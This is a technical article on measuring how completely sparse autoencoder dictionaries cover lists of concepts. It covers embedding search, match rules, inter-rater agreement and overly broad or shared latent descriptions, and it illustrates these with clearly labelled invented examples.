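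In *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained language models to refuse harmful requests. They identified the latents whose average activity differed most between safe and unsafe responses, and used the directions of those latents as a starting point for training. To check what the latents represented, they had Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, read each one's description on Neuronpedia and decide whether it was relevant to AI safety.

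The prompt's list of relevant kinds of latent was explicitly open-ended and included ones for harmful content, deception and privacy leakage. Wang and colleagues' examples include latents described as "Personal and identifiable information" and "Legal considerations and regulations". Both can be defended as relevant, but the first would be a doubtful match for the concept "privacy leakage", since plenty of text contains personal information without leaking it.

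A model that reads the descriptions can also mistake a related concept for the same one if the question's wording encourages this. A prompt for a coverage count should ask whether the description names the concept and state how specific the description has to be.

The reading model is also limited by the descriptions, which Wang and colleagues warn can be imprecise. When they amplified 50 of the safety latents together while the model answered harmful prompts, the average toxicity score fell from 0.42 to 0.28. This is decent evidence that the set as a whole affects safety, but it doesn't show that any particular description is right.

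*Qwen-Scope* uses a similar filter to create training data. A judge model scores each description from 0 to 1 for relevance to safety training, and the latents above a threshold become targets. Another model writes prompts based on the targets' descriptions. *Qwen-Scope* keeps a prompt only if it activates the intended latent, so prompts based on a misleading description are likely to fail the test.

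The same work reports 99.74% coverage, which is the share of target latents that at least one example in the new data activated. This figure doesn't measure what share of a concept list the dictionary contains.

### A cheap shortlist and a careful reader

Asking a model about every concept and every description quickly becomes a lot of work. With 200 concepts and a dictionary of 16,384 latents, the number of pairs is

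$$200 \times 16{,}384 = 3{,}276{,}800$$

If each question takes 150 tokens, the total is about 490 million tokens. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, that would cost about $490. Repeating this for all 26 layers in ConceptViz would involve 85 million pairs and cost nearly $13,000.

The usual solution is to run an embedding search first and have the reading model look only at the most similar descriptions. A shortlist of 20 descriptions per concept leaves

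$$200 \times 20 = 4{,}000$$

judgements, which would cost about 60 cents on the same assumptions. The embedding search still compares all 3.3 million pairs, but only has to embed 16,584 texts. Comparing them takes roughly 10 billion multiplications, which an ordinary laptop can do in seconds. With so few judgements left, the searcher can afford a better reading model, a longer prompt with a definition of each concept, or several answers to each question.

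The reading model can't choose a description that isn't on the shortlist. This matters most for concepts with many close relatives, because related descriptions can fill all 20 places before the right one appears. Adding every string match to the shortlist is an easy safeguard for names, especially rare ones that the embedding model may represent badly. A longer shortlist misses fewer correct descriptions but gives the reading model more chances to accept a wrong one.

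A shortlist can also come from differences in latents' activity, which is how Wang and colleagues made theirs. This method can find a latent whose description is misleading, but it requires texts with and without the concept, a requirement that description search is meant to avoid.

Another option is to show the reading model one description along with the whole concept list and ask which entries the description names. This reduces the 3.3 million pairs to 16,384 questions. If the list takes 1,000 tokens and the rest of the question takes 150, the total is about 19 million tokens, or $19 at the assumed price, which is affordable without a shortlist. The drawback is that each answer covers 200 comparisons. The model may overlook an entry, or choose the closest one when none is right, and there is little room to define every concept. It would be sensible to compare a sample of these answers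 with answers to single questions before relying on them.

### One borough and eight descriptions

This example is invented, including the descriptions and similarity scores. Suppose a concept list contains the London Borough of Camden. The string search looks for "Camden" anywhere in a description. The embedding search keeps the five most similar descriptions. The reading model checks whether a description identifies the borough, either by name or by details that fit no other place.

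| Description | Relation to the borough | Contains "Camden" | Similarity | In the top five | Reading model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "references to the London Borough of Camden" | Exact name | Yes | 0.91 | Yes | Yes |
| "references to the London Borough of Islington" | Neighbouring borough | No | 0.76 | Yes | No |
| "London boroughs and their councils" | Wider category | No | 0.70 | Yes | No |
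| "the north London borough that includes Hampstead and Kentish Town" | Paraphrase | No | 0.68 | Yes | Yes |
| "markets and music venues in Camden Town" | District within it | Yes | 0.66 | Yes | No |
| "Camden, New Jersey" | Another place with the same name | Yes | 0.58 | No | No |
| "the historian William Camden" | Person with the same name | Yes | 0.52 | No | No |
| "the British Museum and its collections" | Landmark in it | No | 0.38 | No | No |

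The string search returns four descriptions, but only one names the borough. Searching for "Borough of Camden" would remove the three wrong results, but both searches miss the paraphrase because it doesn't contain the name.

The embedding search ranks the exact name first and finds the paraphrase, but it ranks Islington second. The descriptions of the two boroughs differ by one word, and the places have much in common. If the search returned every result above a threshold of 0.5 instead of the top five, it would return everything except the British Museum.

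The reading model accepts the two correct descriptions, although this requires knowledge that Hampstead and Kentish Town are in Camden. A weaker model might reject the paraphrase. Camden Town is a closer call, and a looser match rule could accept it because it is part of the borough. If the reading model were given only the embedding search's top five, the result would be the same, with five judgements instead of eight.

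These differences don't affect the coverage count when the first description is present, because every method returns it and counts Camden as found. The counts can differ when the dictionary has no latent for the borough. If the descriptions with the exact name and the paraphrase were missing, the string search would still return the historian, the city in New Jersey and Camden Town, and the embedding search would still return Islington. If any result counted as a match, both searches would record the borough as found. The reading model would reject all six remaining descriptions and correctly count the borough as absent.

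The opposite error occurs if the paraphrase is the only correct description left. A search for "Borough of Camden" would then find nothing, and the count would be one too low. A search for "Camden" alone would give the right count, but only by accident, because it would match the borough to the historian or to one of the other wrong results.

### Why one threshold doesn't suit every concept

No similarity threshold can separate the right descriptions of Camden in the table from the wrong ones. Any threshold low enough to include the paraphrase (0.68) also includes the description of Islington (0.76) and the general description of London boroughs (0.70). A threshold of 0.80 excludes all the wrong descriptions along with the paraphrase, but Camden still counts as found because the description with its exact name passes.

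But the same threshold has to work for the rest of the list. Suppose another entry is "understatement", and the dictionary has a latent described as "saying less than one means, often for comic effect". In this example, which is also invented, the correct description has a similarity of 0.61 and the closest wrong one has 0.45. A threshold of 0.80 would count understatement as absent. A threshold of 0.55 would find it, but would also match Camden to the Islington latent if Camden had no latent of its own.

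Some of this variation comes from wording. An explainer can repeat a proper name exactly, which gives a very high similarity, but it usually paraphrases an abstract idea. Wrong matches also score higher for a borough than for a more isolated concept, because dozens of related concepts have nearly identical descriptions. A one-word entry such as "interest" poses another problem because its vector has to represent several meanings at once.

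Thresholds don't carry over between embedding models either. Yan and colleagues' default of 0.5 applies to the similarities that Neuronpedia calculates, and another model may give generally higher or lower values for the same pairs of texts. Anyone who changes the embedding model has to choose the threshold again, and anyone who reports a coverage figure based on a threshold should name the model that produced the similarities.

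One partial fix is to measure each similarity against the others for the same concept. If $\mu_c$ is the average similarity between concept $c$ and all the descriptions in the dictionary, and $\sigma_c$ is their standard deviation, the adjusted score for description $i$ is

$$s'_{i,c} = \frac{\cos(q_c, d_i) - \mu_c}{\sigma_c}$$

This helps when one concept has higher similarities than another across the dictionary. If understatement had an average of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.08, its correct description would score 5.75. If Camden had an average of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the description of Islington would score 5.6. A threshold of 5.7 would accept the correct description for understatement and reject the Islington description for Camden, which no threshold on the original similarities could do.

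But the adjustment can't change the order of results for a single concept. Camden's paraphrase would score 4.8, still below Islington, so the same threshold would reject it. Finding the paraphrase without also accepting Islington requires reading both descriptions.

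## Deciding whether a description names the concept

A careful reader can tell a description of Camden from one of Islington, but descriptions are harder to judge when they mention the concept as one example among several or cover only part of it. The match rule must state whether such descriptions count, and a different rule can produce a very different coverage count for the same dictionary and descriptions.

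*Scaling Monosemanticity* has probably the best-known count that depends on such a rule. Templeton and colleagues wanted to know how completely their dictionaries covered families of concepts, such as the world's major cities. The version they posted in May 2026 has the same figures as the original.

### How the Claude 3 Sonnet study worked

For each concept, Templeton and colleagues followed three steps:

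1. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short prompt naming the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which latents were active on the final token.
2. They took the five latents with the strongest activations and had Sonnet write a description of what each one responds to.
3. A human rater read the five descriptions and judged whether any of them specifically indicated the concept, or some subset of it, as the most important part of the latent.

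The hybrid method uses activations to choose candidate latents, as in a test on labelled texts, and then uses their written descriptions to decide the match, as in a description search.

Choosing candidates by activation prevents a concept from being matched to a latent that never activates on it, which can happen when only the descriptions are searched. For instance, a search for neon might return the helium latent described as "names of chemical elements". In this study that latent could not become a candidate for neon, because it would be inactive on the prompt. One prompt is a very small test, but it checks whether the latent activates on an example of the concept, which a description can't establish. Templeton and colleagues say they had trouble measuring how reliably a latent activates on text that fits its description.

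The first step also reduces the number of comparisons. At an error rate of one in 100,000 per comparison, the chance of a wrong match for an absent concept falls from about 48% with 65,536 latents to 0.005% with five candidates. The actual gain is smaller because these five are the latents most likely to be near misses. For example, a prompt about Feynman tends to activate latents for physicists, famous scientists and perhaps surnames. Differences in wording also matter less, since the rater reads all five descriptions whether or not they share a word with the concept.

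But the cut-off at five misses some relevant latents, because up to 300 latents were active on an average token and the rater saw only the top five. In another experiment in the same work, Templeton and colleagues had Sonnet complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Latents for California and the Los Angeles Lakers were among the five with the largest effect on the answer, yet they ranked 97th and 70th by activation across the prompt. The sentence mentions neither California nor the Lakers, so this is a harder case than a prompt that names its concept.

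Reading only the final token can also miss the right latent. The California latent in that experiment was most active on text after the word "California" and less active on the word itself, so a prompt ending in "California" would make it less likely to reach the top five. The wording of the prompt could matter too, since "The physicist Richard Feynman" may activate physics latents that take up some of the five places. Using several prompts per concept, with a few words after the name, would catch some of these misses but leave more descriptions to read.

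### "Such as" and "especially"

Templeton and colleagues illustrate the boundary of their match rule in a footnote. For the concept Richard Feynman, the description "mentions of mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" doesn't count as a match. It would count with "especially" in place of "such as", though they say only just.

Neither description is limited to Feynman, since both cover other physicists. The second still passes under the other part of the rule, because "especially" makes Feynman the most important part of the pattern. The first fails because "such as" makes him only one example.

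It is reasonable to read "especially Feynman" as naming the concept and "such as Feynman" as only giving an example, but the explainer may not have chosen its words that carefully. Suppose an explainer reads twenty activating examples, six of them about Feynman. It might write "such as" on one run and "especially" on the next, so Feynman would be counted as absent the first time and found the second, even though the latent is the same. To check whether the latent responds more strongly to Feynman than to other physicists, one could compare its activations on passages about him with those on passages about Dirac or Oppenheimer.

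Templeton and colleagues say most cases were much more clear-cut, which is believable for famous people. They label one latent in their dictionary of 4 million "Richard Feynman", and the most strongly activating examples they show all mention him by name.

### What the study found

In their largest dictionary, which had 34 million latents, Templeton and colleagues found latents for about 60% of London's 32 boroughs, or about 19. Changing the decision for one borough would move the figure by about three percentage points. Sonnet could list every borough when asked, and could name tens of streets in many of them, so they took the missing latents as a sign that the model has many more features than the dictionary had captured.

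*Scaling Monosemanticity* also warns that a concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstructed activations. For example, a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together be enough to identify New York City. So although this method found no dedicated latent for about 13 of the London boroughs, the SAE may still have represented them through combinations of other latents.

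A second part of the study looked at four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Each had 100 to 200 concepts. Templeton and colleagues compared the matches with how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAEs' training data. Elements that the text mentions often almost always had a latent, and rarely mentioned ones did not. For each dictionary they then found the frequency at which a concept becomes more than 50% likely to have a latent. It was slightly below

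$$f_{50} \approx \frac{1}{N_{\text{live}}}$$

where $N_{\text{live}}$ is the number of live latents, meaning those active at least once in a sample of ten million tokens. About 12 million latents were live in the largest dictionary, so its 50% point was a little rarer than one mention per 12 million tokens. The smaller dictionaries had roughly 1 million and 2.7 million live latents, which puts their 50% points near one mention per 1 million and 2.7 million tokens. The threshold was similar across the four categories, and when Templeton and colleagues rescaled the curves by the number of live latents, all three roughly overlapped.

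The definition of a live latent makes the largest dictionary's figure a bit uncertain. A concept that occurs once in 12 million tokens has a fair chance of being absent from a sample of 10 million, so some of the latents classed as dead may respond to concepts too rare to appear in the sample.

These numbers come from one layer of one model from 2024, and there seems to be no direct replication on another model. Later work mostly supports the link with frequency. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) offers a simple explanation. If each concept is separate and adds a fixed error whenever it appears without its own latent, the best use of $N$ latents is to give one to each of the $N$ most frequent concepts. If the frequencies also follow Zipf's law, where the $n$th most common item is about $1/n$ as frequent as the most common one, the rarest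 concept to get a latent has a frequency proportional to $1/N$. Rarity had the same effect in an image model that Klotz and colleagues studied. Their SAE had no dedicated latent for birds with purple underparts, which appeared in very few of the training pictures.

The nearest thing to a later count is by Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models and checked them for word prefixes, cities and biological species. They didn't use descriptions. For each concept, they picked the latent and activation threshold with the best F1 on labelled texts, then measured F1 again on texts they had held back. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of texts activating the latent that contain the concept, with recall $R$, the share of texts containing the concept that activate it:

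$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Average F1 was highest in the two largest dictionaries for both broad and narrow concepts. This matches the trend in Sonnet but can't confirm the 60% or the 50% point.

*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing SAEs, gives some evidence to the contrary. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, most SAE designs scored worse on measures of how well latents detect and separate concepts. The suggested cause is splitting, which can leave a larger dictionary with more latents about a subject but no single latent that covers it.

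Templeton and colleagues estimated that a concept seen once in a billion tokens would need a billion live latents. They extrapolated this from three dictionaries, and a billion is about 80 times the number of live latents in the largest. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) states the estimate more firmly, citing them as having found that dictionaries on the order of billions are necessary for rare concepts.

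### Three rules, one set of descriptions

Match rules differ mainly in how they treat descriptions that are narrower or broader than the concept. A strict rule accepts a description only if its main subject is the concept. A subset-allowed rule, like the one in the Sonnet study, also accepts descriptions of a part or kind of the concept, and broader descriptions that single out the concept. A loose rule accepts all of these, as well as descriptions of closely associated topics and of broader categories that include the concept.

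Take a concept list of ten musical instruments. The descriptions below are invented, and each is the closest one that the search returned.

| Concept | Closest description | Strict | Subset allowed | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violin | "references to violins" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Piano | "the piano" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Guitar | "electric guitars" | No | Yes | Yes |
| Drum | "snare drums in marching bands" | No | Yes | Yes |
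| Cello | "string instruments, especially the cello" | No | Yes | Yes |
| Harp | "orchestral instruments such as the harp" | No | No | Yes |
| Oboe | "woodwind instruments" | No | No | Yes |
| Trumpet | "jazz bands and their players" | No | No | Yes |
| Banjo | "bluegrass music" | No | No | Yes |
| Organ | "organ transplants" | No | No | No |
| **Coverage** | | **20%** | **50%** | **90%** |

The same ten descriptions give a coverage figure of 20%, 50% or 90%, depending on how strict the matching rule is. Most real lists would have far fewer borderline cases, so their coverage should vary less. It will still rise as the rule loosens, because every description that passes a stricter rule here also passes the looser ones.

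Which of the three rules is right depends on the purpose. The strict rule suits someone who wants a latent to detect any mention of a guitar, since a latent for electric guitars would be inactive on classical ones. The subset-allowed rule is better for checking whether the dictionary has any latent specifically about guitars. The loose rule is hard to defend for a coverage count, though it's useful for finding latents to inspect.

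Whether a subset counts as a match also affects comparisons between dictionaries of different sizes. Peng and colleagues tracked the concept "begins with the letter a". With 512 latents, the best latent was active on 96% of the examples beginning with "ab". With 2,048 latents, separate latents had appeared for "ab", "ap" and "as", and the general latent was active on only 24% of the "ab" examples. F1 for the letter fell at first, then rose again in much larger dictionaries. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active latents at once as the largest. When latents split like this, a strict rule would show coverage of broad concepts falling, but under a rule that allows subsets the count would stay level or rise, because "words beginning with ab" passes as a subset of words beginning with "a".

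In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to describe a latent from its direction, without reading any activating examples. A judge model then compared each new description with the one on Neuronpedia. It accepted pairs whose concepts were synonymous, overlapping or directly associated, or where one was a subset of the other. Even under this loose rule, their main model's descriptions matched for only 56% of a sample of 1,000 latents with high-quality reference descriptions. The rule is fine for checking that two descriptions are about roughly the same thing, but a coverage count needs a stricter one.

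A study should publish the wording of its rule along with a few boundary cases. Without the Feynman footnote, "specifically indicated" could mean several things, so the footnote does more to explain the 60% figure than the formal rule does.

### Names with more than one meaning

The match for "organ" in the table failed every rule because its description is about organ transplants and the intended concept is the instrument. A rater who sees only the word "organ" in the list could reasonably accept that description. The simplest remedy is to add a short definition to each entry, such as "organ (the keyboard instrument)". For a person, the prompt "The physicist Richard Feynman" similarly makes clear who is meant.

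The element lead caused a related problem in the Sonnet study. Templeton and colleagues measured each concept's frequency by searching the text for its name with a space on either side, so every "lead singer" and "lead role" counted as a mention of the metal. An element could therefore look common but have no latent, which would obscure the relation between frequency and coverage. The search also missed names followed by a comma or a full stop. For the four-category comparison, they concentrated on words with few other common meanings. That was sensible, but it means we can learn little from their results about how the method handles ambiguous names.

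Latents can be ambiguous as well. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examines which latents are active on words with two senses. Across five layers of a model, between 18% and 33% of the latents that were regularly active on such a word responded about equally to both senses. Increasing the number of latents from about 32,000 to 128,000 made little difference.

A prompt that ends in "the metal lead" could activate a latent for the word "lead" in any sense. If the latent's description reads "the word 'lead'", a strict rule should reject it as a match for the element, since the latent doesn't distinguish the metal from a lead singer. If the description mentions only the metal but the latent also activates on other senses, no match rule can reveal them.

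### Human and model raters

In the Sonnet study, one team member, Hoagy Cunningham, ran the analysis and labelled the latents. Templeton and colleagues don't report whether a second rater would have made the same decisions. The boundary case suggests a few would have been different.

People differ in how specific they expect a description to be. In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025), participants wrote labels for concepts illustrated by scenes of people on railway tracks. Some regularly included what the person was doing, while others almost never did and wrote only "person on tracks". Even when a concept depended on someone's appearance, some participants wrote just "person" or "man". Raters with such different habits will probably disagree about whether a description is specific enough.

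A language model is a much cheaper rater than a person and can apply all three rules to the same descriptions in a few minutes. Its prompt should include the boundary cases as well as the rule, because a model will usually pick an interpretation of "most important part" where a person may ask what it means.

Measured agreement between human and model labels can depend on whether partial matches count. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), a person wrote titles and descriptions for 15 categories from an SAE without seeing the language model's labels. Eight of the person's labels matched the model's exactly, six matched partly and one did not match. Agreement is 53% if only exact matches count and 93% if partial matches count too. In the partial matches, the person tended to describe the subject of the text, while the model described the text's role in the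 reasoning.

### Measuring agreement

The plain percentage of decisions on which two raters agree can be misleading, because most candidate descriptions are not matches. Two raters who both reject nearly everything will agree nearly all the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each rater said yes at random, at their usual rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

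Suppose two raters judge 1,000 pairs, made up of five descriptions for each of 200 concepts. Each accepts 60 pairs, and 40 of these are the same. They disagree on 40 pairs, so $p_o$ is 0.96. Chance alone would give

$$p_e = 0.06 \times 0.06 + 0.94 \times 0.94 \approx 0.887$$

and kappa is about 0.65. The 96% sounds excellent, but each rater rejected a third of the other's matches.

Published values for similar tasks are often somewhat higher. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), two experts sorted SAE latents into categories and agreed on 84.2% of them, with a kappa of 0.79. Both had seen GPT-4o's suggestions before deciding, which probably raised their agreement. A third expert settled the disagreements. Raters for a coverage count should work separately and without seeing a model's answer first.

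A model rater's kappa is easiest to interpret next to the kappa between people on the same items. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark unrelated to SAEs, reports both for a yes-or-no question about whether a chatbot's reply breaks a rule. The judge model agreed with human annotators 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and pairs of humans agreed 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76), so the model was nearly as consistent with people as they were with one another. A different judge model had a kappa of only 0.60 on the same task, so a good result for one model doesn't guarantee one for another.

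If raters give scores instead of a yes or no, correlation is a poor substitute for kappa. A model that scores every description one point higher than a person does would correlate perfectly with that person's scores but still accept more matches at any fixed cut-off. For this reason, *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses correlation only as a first filter, then compares each model's kappa with a human baseline of 0.80.

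Another option is the alternative annotator test, which checks whether a model agrees with a group of human annotators about as well as each member of the group does. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) applies it to a task close to matching. Three graduate students and a model each chose which of three sets of texts fitted a latent's description. On 100 latents, the model passed against all three students, though the test allowed it to do slightly worse than the students because it costs less.

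Two raters can have a good kappa and still report very different coverage. With the same 1,000 pairs, suppose the first rater still accepts 60, while the second accepts those 60 and 40 more. They again agree on 96% of pairs, and kappa rises to 0.73. If each accepted pair belongs to a different concept, the first rater reports 30% coverage and the second reports 50%. In the earlier example, both would have reported 30%, because they accepted the same number of pairs. Kappa was lower there because they chose different pairs. A study with two raters should therefore publish each rater's coverage count as well as the kappa.

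## False matches from vague, broad or shared descriptions

Two raters who apply a strict match rule and agree on every decision can still count a concept that the SAE never learned, because they only compare the concept with a latent's description and can't tell whether that description is accurate. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats each description as a hypothesis about the latent's behaviour. It counts a few selected activating examples as weak evidence and correct predictions on unseen texts as moderate evidence. Stronger evidence requires counterexamples and a check that the description separates the latent from similar ones. Most published descriptions seem to come with a detection or fuzzing score at best, so coverage counts generally rely on weak or moderate evidence.

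A description can cause a false match if its latent responds to only a fraction of what the description names, or if many latents share the same description.

### Descriptions broader than their latents

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Gemma 2 9B. Neuronpedia described one latent as "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A text written to fit this description, about a button in an HTML template, produced an activation of 0. A text about the core library of the programming language Dart produced 135.5, above the highest value Neuronpedia had on record for that latent (80.6).

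An explainer can produce an overly broad description when its example passages fit several categories. If every passage contains Dart code, then "Dart's core library", "Dart code", "programming" and "technical text" all fit equally well, and the explainer may default to a short, familiar category. Using only the strongest activating examples leaves out borderline passages that could have shown where the pattern stops. Scoring rarely corrects the description, because random contrast texts seldom include the extra cases that a broad description covers.

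The effect on a coverage count depends on which concepts are on the list. If the list includes "web development", even a strict rule falsely matches it to the Dart latent, because the latent's description names that concept. If the list includes "HTML", a loose rule falsely matches that to the latent too. If the list includes "programming languages", a rule that allows subsets would accept the latent even if its description were perfect, because Dart is a programming language, so that match would be correct by luck.

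In another case from He and colleagues, GPT-5 described a latent as "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s'". The latent responds to the word "Hates" in film titles, and its activation was 0 on a text full of ordinary verbs such as "checks" and "signs". He and colleagues call the description a false abstraction, but it may be better to call it far too broad, because "hates" is a verb of that kind. A search for grammatical concepts would match this latent, and nothing in the description's wording would make a rater suspicious.

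He and colleagues chose these two cases as illustrations, but they also measured how often descriptions fail in this way. They took 300 latents from each of six layers across three models and had a language model write ten new sentences from each description. A sentence passed if it activated the latent to more than half its highest recorded value. An easier test used five texts that fit the description and five neutral ones, and a latent passed if its average activation was higher on the fitting texts.

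| Who wrote the description | Sentences that passed the strict test | Latents that passed the easier test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (Neuronpedia's default) | 16–38% | 38–70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19–56% | 42–86% |
| GPT-5 | 19–54% | 47–86% |
| SAEExplainer | 27–58% | 51–84% |

The strict test is hard to pass, since a sentence can express the right concept and still activate the latent only weakly. The results of the easier test are more worrying. With the default descriptions, between 30% and 62% of latents, depending on which of the six layers was tested, were no more active on texts that fit the description than on neutral texts. Overly broad descriptions are one reason, but the test can't distinguish them from wrong descriptions or from latents that respond unreliably.

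SAEExplainer, in the last row, is a model that He and colleagues trained to describe a latent from its direction. It proposes several descriptions, another model writes texts from each, and training favours the description whose texts activate the latent most. For one latent, an early description was "HTML tags and their attributes", and none of the ten test sentences passed. After training, the description specified superscript tags, and all ten passed. But rewarding the highest activation will tend to favour narrow descriptions, and He and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off with broader meaning. Using such descriptions in a coverage count would probably remove some false matches and add some misses.

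Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, try to fix the scoring by replacing random contrast sentences with close negatives, which are selected by similarity and more likely to expose a wrong description. For a latent that responds only to helium, good close negatives would be sentences about neon signs or oxygen tanks. The description "names of chemical elements" fits these sentences, but the latent is inactive on them, so the description loses points. Ma and colleagues report that choosing negatives this way exposes biases in existing interpretability methods.

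They also split each description into separate components, so that both meanings of a latent with two unrelated meanings can be recorded, and have the explainer refine its descriptions repeatedly in a tree-shaped search. Both changes improved the descriptions. The separate components should help a coverage count, because a single phrase for a latent with two meanings is often a vague category that covers both.

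Close negatives only test the boundaries that someone thinks to check. A set of sentences about other gases would show that "noble gases" is too broad a description of the helium latent, but it wouldn't reveal that the latent also ignores helium in astronomy. FADE's clarity score instead uses texts that a model writes from the description, so it can find failures far from the activating examples, but the score depends on which texts that model produces as typical.

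The clearest sign of a broad description in search results is one latent that matches many concepts. If latent 4,012 is the only match for neon, argon, krypton and xenon, the searcher should suspect that the dictionary has one latent for something related to these gases and none for most of the four. The next step is to write a sentence about each gas and see which sentences activate the latent.

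### Many latents with one description

A broad description is wrong about its latent. A description can also be right about its latent and fit a hundred others equally well. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, calls this a collision and measures it in a public set of latents that researchers had labelled by hand for a study of circuits, the groups of latents that work together on a task. The set has 722 latents from Gemma 2 2B and a much smaller model, Pythia 70M, but only 235 different labels. Some 82.1% of the latents share their label with at least one other, and 101 of them have the label "plural nouns". (McCann gives 470 latents for Gemma and 277 for Pythia, and removing the one duplicate that the paper mentions leaves 746 rather than 722.)

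McCann summarises the sharing with a measure from information theory. If $N$ is the number of latents and $n_a$ is the number that have label $a$, the information that a label gives about which latent it belongs to is

$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N} \log_2 n_a$$

The first term is the number of bits, or perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions, needed to identify one latent. The sum is the average number still needed after reading the label. Suppose there are four latents, two labelled "plural nouns", one "he" and one "she". Identifying one takes 2 bits. Half the time the label is "plural nouns", which two latents share, so one more bit is needed. The sum is therefore 0.5, and the labels provide 1.5 bits.

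For the 722 latents, the maximum is 9.50 bits and the labels resolve 6.65, or 70%. This percentage makes the labels seem more precise than they are, because bits are logarithmic and the remaining 2.85 bits correspond to choosing among about seven latents. The label "plural nouns" alone accounts for 0.93 of those 2.85 bits, or about a third of the ambiguity.

McCann argues that the usual scores can't detect when a description fails to distinguish two latents. If both latents have the same description and are active on the same test texts, any score that depends only on description and activity must be the same for both. This is correct but doesn't prove much, since latents that are active on exactly the same texts would be hard to tell apart by any description. In practice, "plural nouns" can get a high detection score for each of two latents that overlap a lot, and neither score will show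 how they differ.

These figures probably overstate the problem for an ordinary dictionary. Thirteen of the fifteen most common labels are about singular and plural forms, and the other two are "he" and "she". These fifteen cover 45% of the latents. A sample of latents from such a narrow subject will have many repeated labels. McCann likewise says that labels resolve only 61.8% of the maximum in Gemma, compared with 80.9% in Pythia, because more of the Gemma latents came from one conceptual area.

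The sample also pools latents from many SAEs, while a coverage count usually uses one SAE. The 101 "plural nouns" latents come from 18 different places in the two models, or about six per place. Some of these may represent the same thing at successive layers. Paulo and colleagues found that SAEs trained on neighbouring layers are highly similar, so even a perfect explainer should repeat labels across layers. McCann accepts that some sharing may be harmless for this reason. But pooling doesn't explain all the repeated labels, because 46 of the 106 labels that occur more than once occur in only one layer, and all ten latents labelled "she" come from a single place.

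People wrote these labels, which average about three words. Some labelers added notes that show how much the labels leave out. According to these notes, some "plural nouns" latents are specific to algebra, scientific writing or objects of prepositions, and others predict the words "are" or "were". McCann expects descriptions from language models to repeat across latents at least as often, and probably more. That isn't obvious, because those descriptions are often longer and so less likely to repeat exactly.

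He and colleagues provide some evidence on descriptions written by language models, though they measured similarity instead of exact repeats. They sampled 2,000 latents from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, took the tenth of pairs whose directions were least alike, and checked what share of those pairs had descriptions among the most similar tenth. If descriptions were unrelated to directions, the share would be 10%. For Neuronpedia's default descriptions it was 15.9%, so these pairs were more likely than average to have similar descriptions.

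Much of the excess must come from the wording of the descriptions, because Claude's descriptions brought the figure down to 6.7% and SAEExplainer's to 3.7%. In one pair, the default descriptions were "Technical terms related to web development and design" and "Technical terms related to databases and software development". SAEExplainer described the first latent in terms of HTML and CSS styling and the second in terms of code for filling and migrating databases. Some of the excess may also arise because latents with opposing directions often concern the same subject, as "he" and "she" do.

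A match can be correct even when several latents share the same description. If the listed concept is "plural nouns", any of the 101 latents is a reasonable match, and the concept still counts only once. Shared descriptions can also make the count more reliable. If five latents share a description that names the concept, and each description has an independent 40% chance of being wrong, the chance that all five are wrong is about 1%. Real errors won't be independent, since the same explainer wrote all five descriptions, but several matches are still better evidence than one.

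Matching becomes unreliable when a listed concept is more specific than the latents' descriptions. For the entry "plural nouns in algebra", a strict rule finds nothing, even though the notes show that one latent fits. A loose rule accepts any of the 101 latents, so it would count the concept as found even if the algebra latent didn't exist. Similarly, a long list of specific concepts, such as bird species or contract clauses, could match a group of latents all described as "birds" or "legal language" without showing which latent, if any, goes with which entry.

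McCann proposes a discrimination score to find such descriptions. For a latent $f$, it first picks the $k$ other latents that are active on the most similar set of texts. For each of these neighbours $g$, it draws a text $t^+$ that activates $f$ but not $g$, and a text $t^-$ that activates $g$ but not $f$. A judge model reads $f$'s description $E$ and estimates how likely $f$ is to be active on each text. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge gives the higher probability to the right text, averaged over the neighbours:

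$$S_{\text{disc}} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{g} \Pr\big[\,J(t^+, E) > J(t^-, E)\,\big]$$

For example, a helium latent might have a neon latent as its neighbour. If the description is "helium", a judge will prefer the text about helium every time, for a score of 1. If the description is "names of chemical elements", the judge can only guess, which should produce a score of about 0.5. But McCann's formula as written counts a tie as a failure, so the score would be 0 if the judge gave both texts the same probability. Counting each tie as a half would fix this.

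With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, the score needs 32 pairs of judgements per latent, which is a lot for a whole dictionary but manageable for a few hundred matches. McCann proposes the score without testing it. Both broad and shared descriptions score poorly. The helium description in the example is broad enough to fail whether or not the neon latent has the same one. This suits a coverage count, where both problems lead to the same false matches.

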